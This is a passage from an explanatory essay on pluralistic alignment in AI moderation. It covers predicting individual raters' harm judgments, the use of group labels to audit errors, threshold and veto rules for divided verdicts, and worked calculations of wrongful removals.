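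Other methods don't assign people to countries. One learns several typical patterns of preference from users' choices and describes each user as a mixture of them. Another condenses those choices into a hidden variable. With either method, a person in region B who dislikes the joke could get answers that suit them without first being treated as an exception to their country.

### Predicting a person and predicting a group

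In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI model can learn about individual raters. They used a language model to generate 62,612 requests to a chatbot, ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, and selected 150, most of them borderline. One hundred Americans each rated all 150 requests from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

The models then had to predict each person's ratings of 50 requests. Without any examples, GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 26.3 points, compared with 38.6 for random guessing. Showing it the group's average ratings of the other 100 requests reduced the error only to 25.4 points, whereas showing it the person's own ratings reduced it to 19.6. GPT-5's error was about the same (19.5) when it was shown the person's own ratings.

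Personal examples clearly helped, but part of the gain may come from learning how each person uses the scale. A model could predict the ratings of a person who rates everything 20 points above average without learning anything about their values. The error was also large, at almost 20 points, and few users would rate 100 requests before using a chatbot.

Yes-or-no verdicts did especially badly. The safety classifier WildGuard was off by 40.3 points when Li and colleagues treated its verdict as either 0 or 100, and by 36.4 when they used its probabilities. If someone rates a request 50, either verdict is off by 50 points. These errors are a good reason to store degrees of harm, but they don't show that WildGuard would block the wrong requests.

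Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%. All the raters lived in the United States, so we can't tell from this study how much region would add, but the low figures for traits are consistent with the small effects of cultural zones in the pooled data.

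A model that assumes a user dislikes the joke because they live in region A is therefore stereotyping on weak evidence. Oh and colleagues warn that grouping people by country can also reinforce the idea that each culture has one fixed set of views. Their data were entirely in English, so the Mexican and Chilean models learned nothing from preferences expressed in Spanish.

Removing group information altogether would make unequal errors harder to find. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups. In the first, 80% of people choose option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is off by 60 percentage points for each group, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct. Only someone who knows which group each answer came from can detect the error.

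The safest use of raters' group labels is to check a system's errors, with enough raters in each group to make the results meaningful. This doesn't require giving the labels to the model or using them to guess a user's opinion. A company should store the labels separately from the raters' verdicts and restrict access to them, since a record that links a rater's religion or sexuality to their opinions could endanger the rater in some countries.

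### Acting on a divided verdict

A chatbot can sometimes avoid choosing between raters. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish models that present a range of views, models that follow a perspective the user specifies, and models that give each answer as often as people do. The chatbot in the example could offer one speech with the joke and one without. A moderation system has fewer options, because a post is either available to a given viewer or not, even if the platform adds a warning or shows it to fewer people.

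Giving each verdict as often as people do would be a bad rule for moderation. A platform that removed the joke 44% of the time would match its raters' opinions perfectly, but two users who posted the same joke could get different verdicts by chance. It needs a fixed rule for turning the distribution into a decision:

| Rule | Verdict on the joke |
|---|---|
| Remove if more than half of raters object | Keep (44% object) |
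| Remove if more than two-thirds object | Keep |
| Remove if more than a quarter object | Remove |
| Weight regions by users (60% in A, 20% each in B and C), then remove above half | Remove (67%) |
| Follow the majority in each region | Remove in A, keep in B and C |
| Remove everywhere if the majority in any region objects | Remove |
| Ask a reviewer if between a third and two-thirds object | Send to a reviewer |

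*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) uses similar thresholds to describe moderation datasets. It groups verdicts by whether they had the support of all raters, more than two-thirds, more than half, or at most half, and finds that the share in each group varies greatly between datasets. A threshold that sends few posts to reviewers in one dataset could therefore send more than they can handle in another.

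A company could also base the threshold on the costs of different mistakes. If p is the probability that a post breaks the policy, removing it does less expected harm than keeping it when:

p > cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed violation)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed violation is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the platform should remove the joke if p is 0.44. But the share of raters who object can differ from p. In the cockroach example, only a few people may have recognised the violation, although it was nearly certain once they explained the phrase. The formula is more reliable after discussion has corrected verdicts that came from missing knowledge.

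People may still reject the results of a rule they consider fair. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) found that people regarded expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but that agreeing with the decision mattered more than the process. Changing a panel until users are satisfied could therefore just reproduce the majority's preferences.

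A veto is meant to protect groups that would lose every vote. If Tigrayans are a minority among an Ethiopian platform's moderators, the platform could remove a post about them whenever most of the Tigrayan moderators consider it incitement, even if the other moderators disagree. Saakyan and colleagues' sensitivity score could help find such posts, because it picks out items that only one group considers unsafe. Oh and colleagues mention a similar approach to training, which reduces a model's error for whichever group currently has the highest error, although a group with unreliable ratings could then dominate the training.

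It is not always obvious who should have the veto. The joke is about women, so a veto for its targets should depend on women's verdicts, but the nine ratings record only the raters' regions. If anyone who takes offence had the veto, a conservative majority in one region could delete defences of same-sex relationships everywhere. Limiting the veto to the targets of an attack that the policy already forbids would prevent this. For reclaimed slurs, a veto against removal may be more useful, because the removed posts often come from the targeted community. Members of that community may still disagree with one another, as Chance and colleagues found.

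Vetoes also increase the number of wrongful removals. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless post, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three raters in a group object is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If any group can veto a post, the share of harmless posts that the platform removes grows with the number of groups:

| Groups with a veto | Harmless posts removed |
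|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 20 | 43% |

If each group had 15 raters and a veto required eight of them, these accidental removals would almost disappear, but the platform would need five times as many ratings. A veto could also send a post to trained reviewers instead of removing it. With three groups of three raters, the reviewers would have to check about 80 of every 1,000 harmless posts, and an urgent call for violence might stay up during the review.
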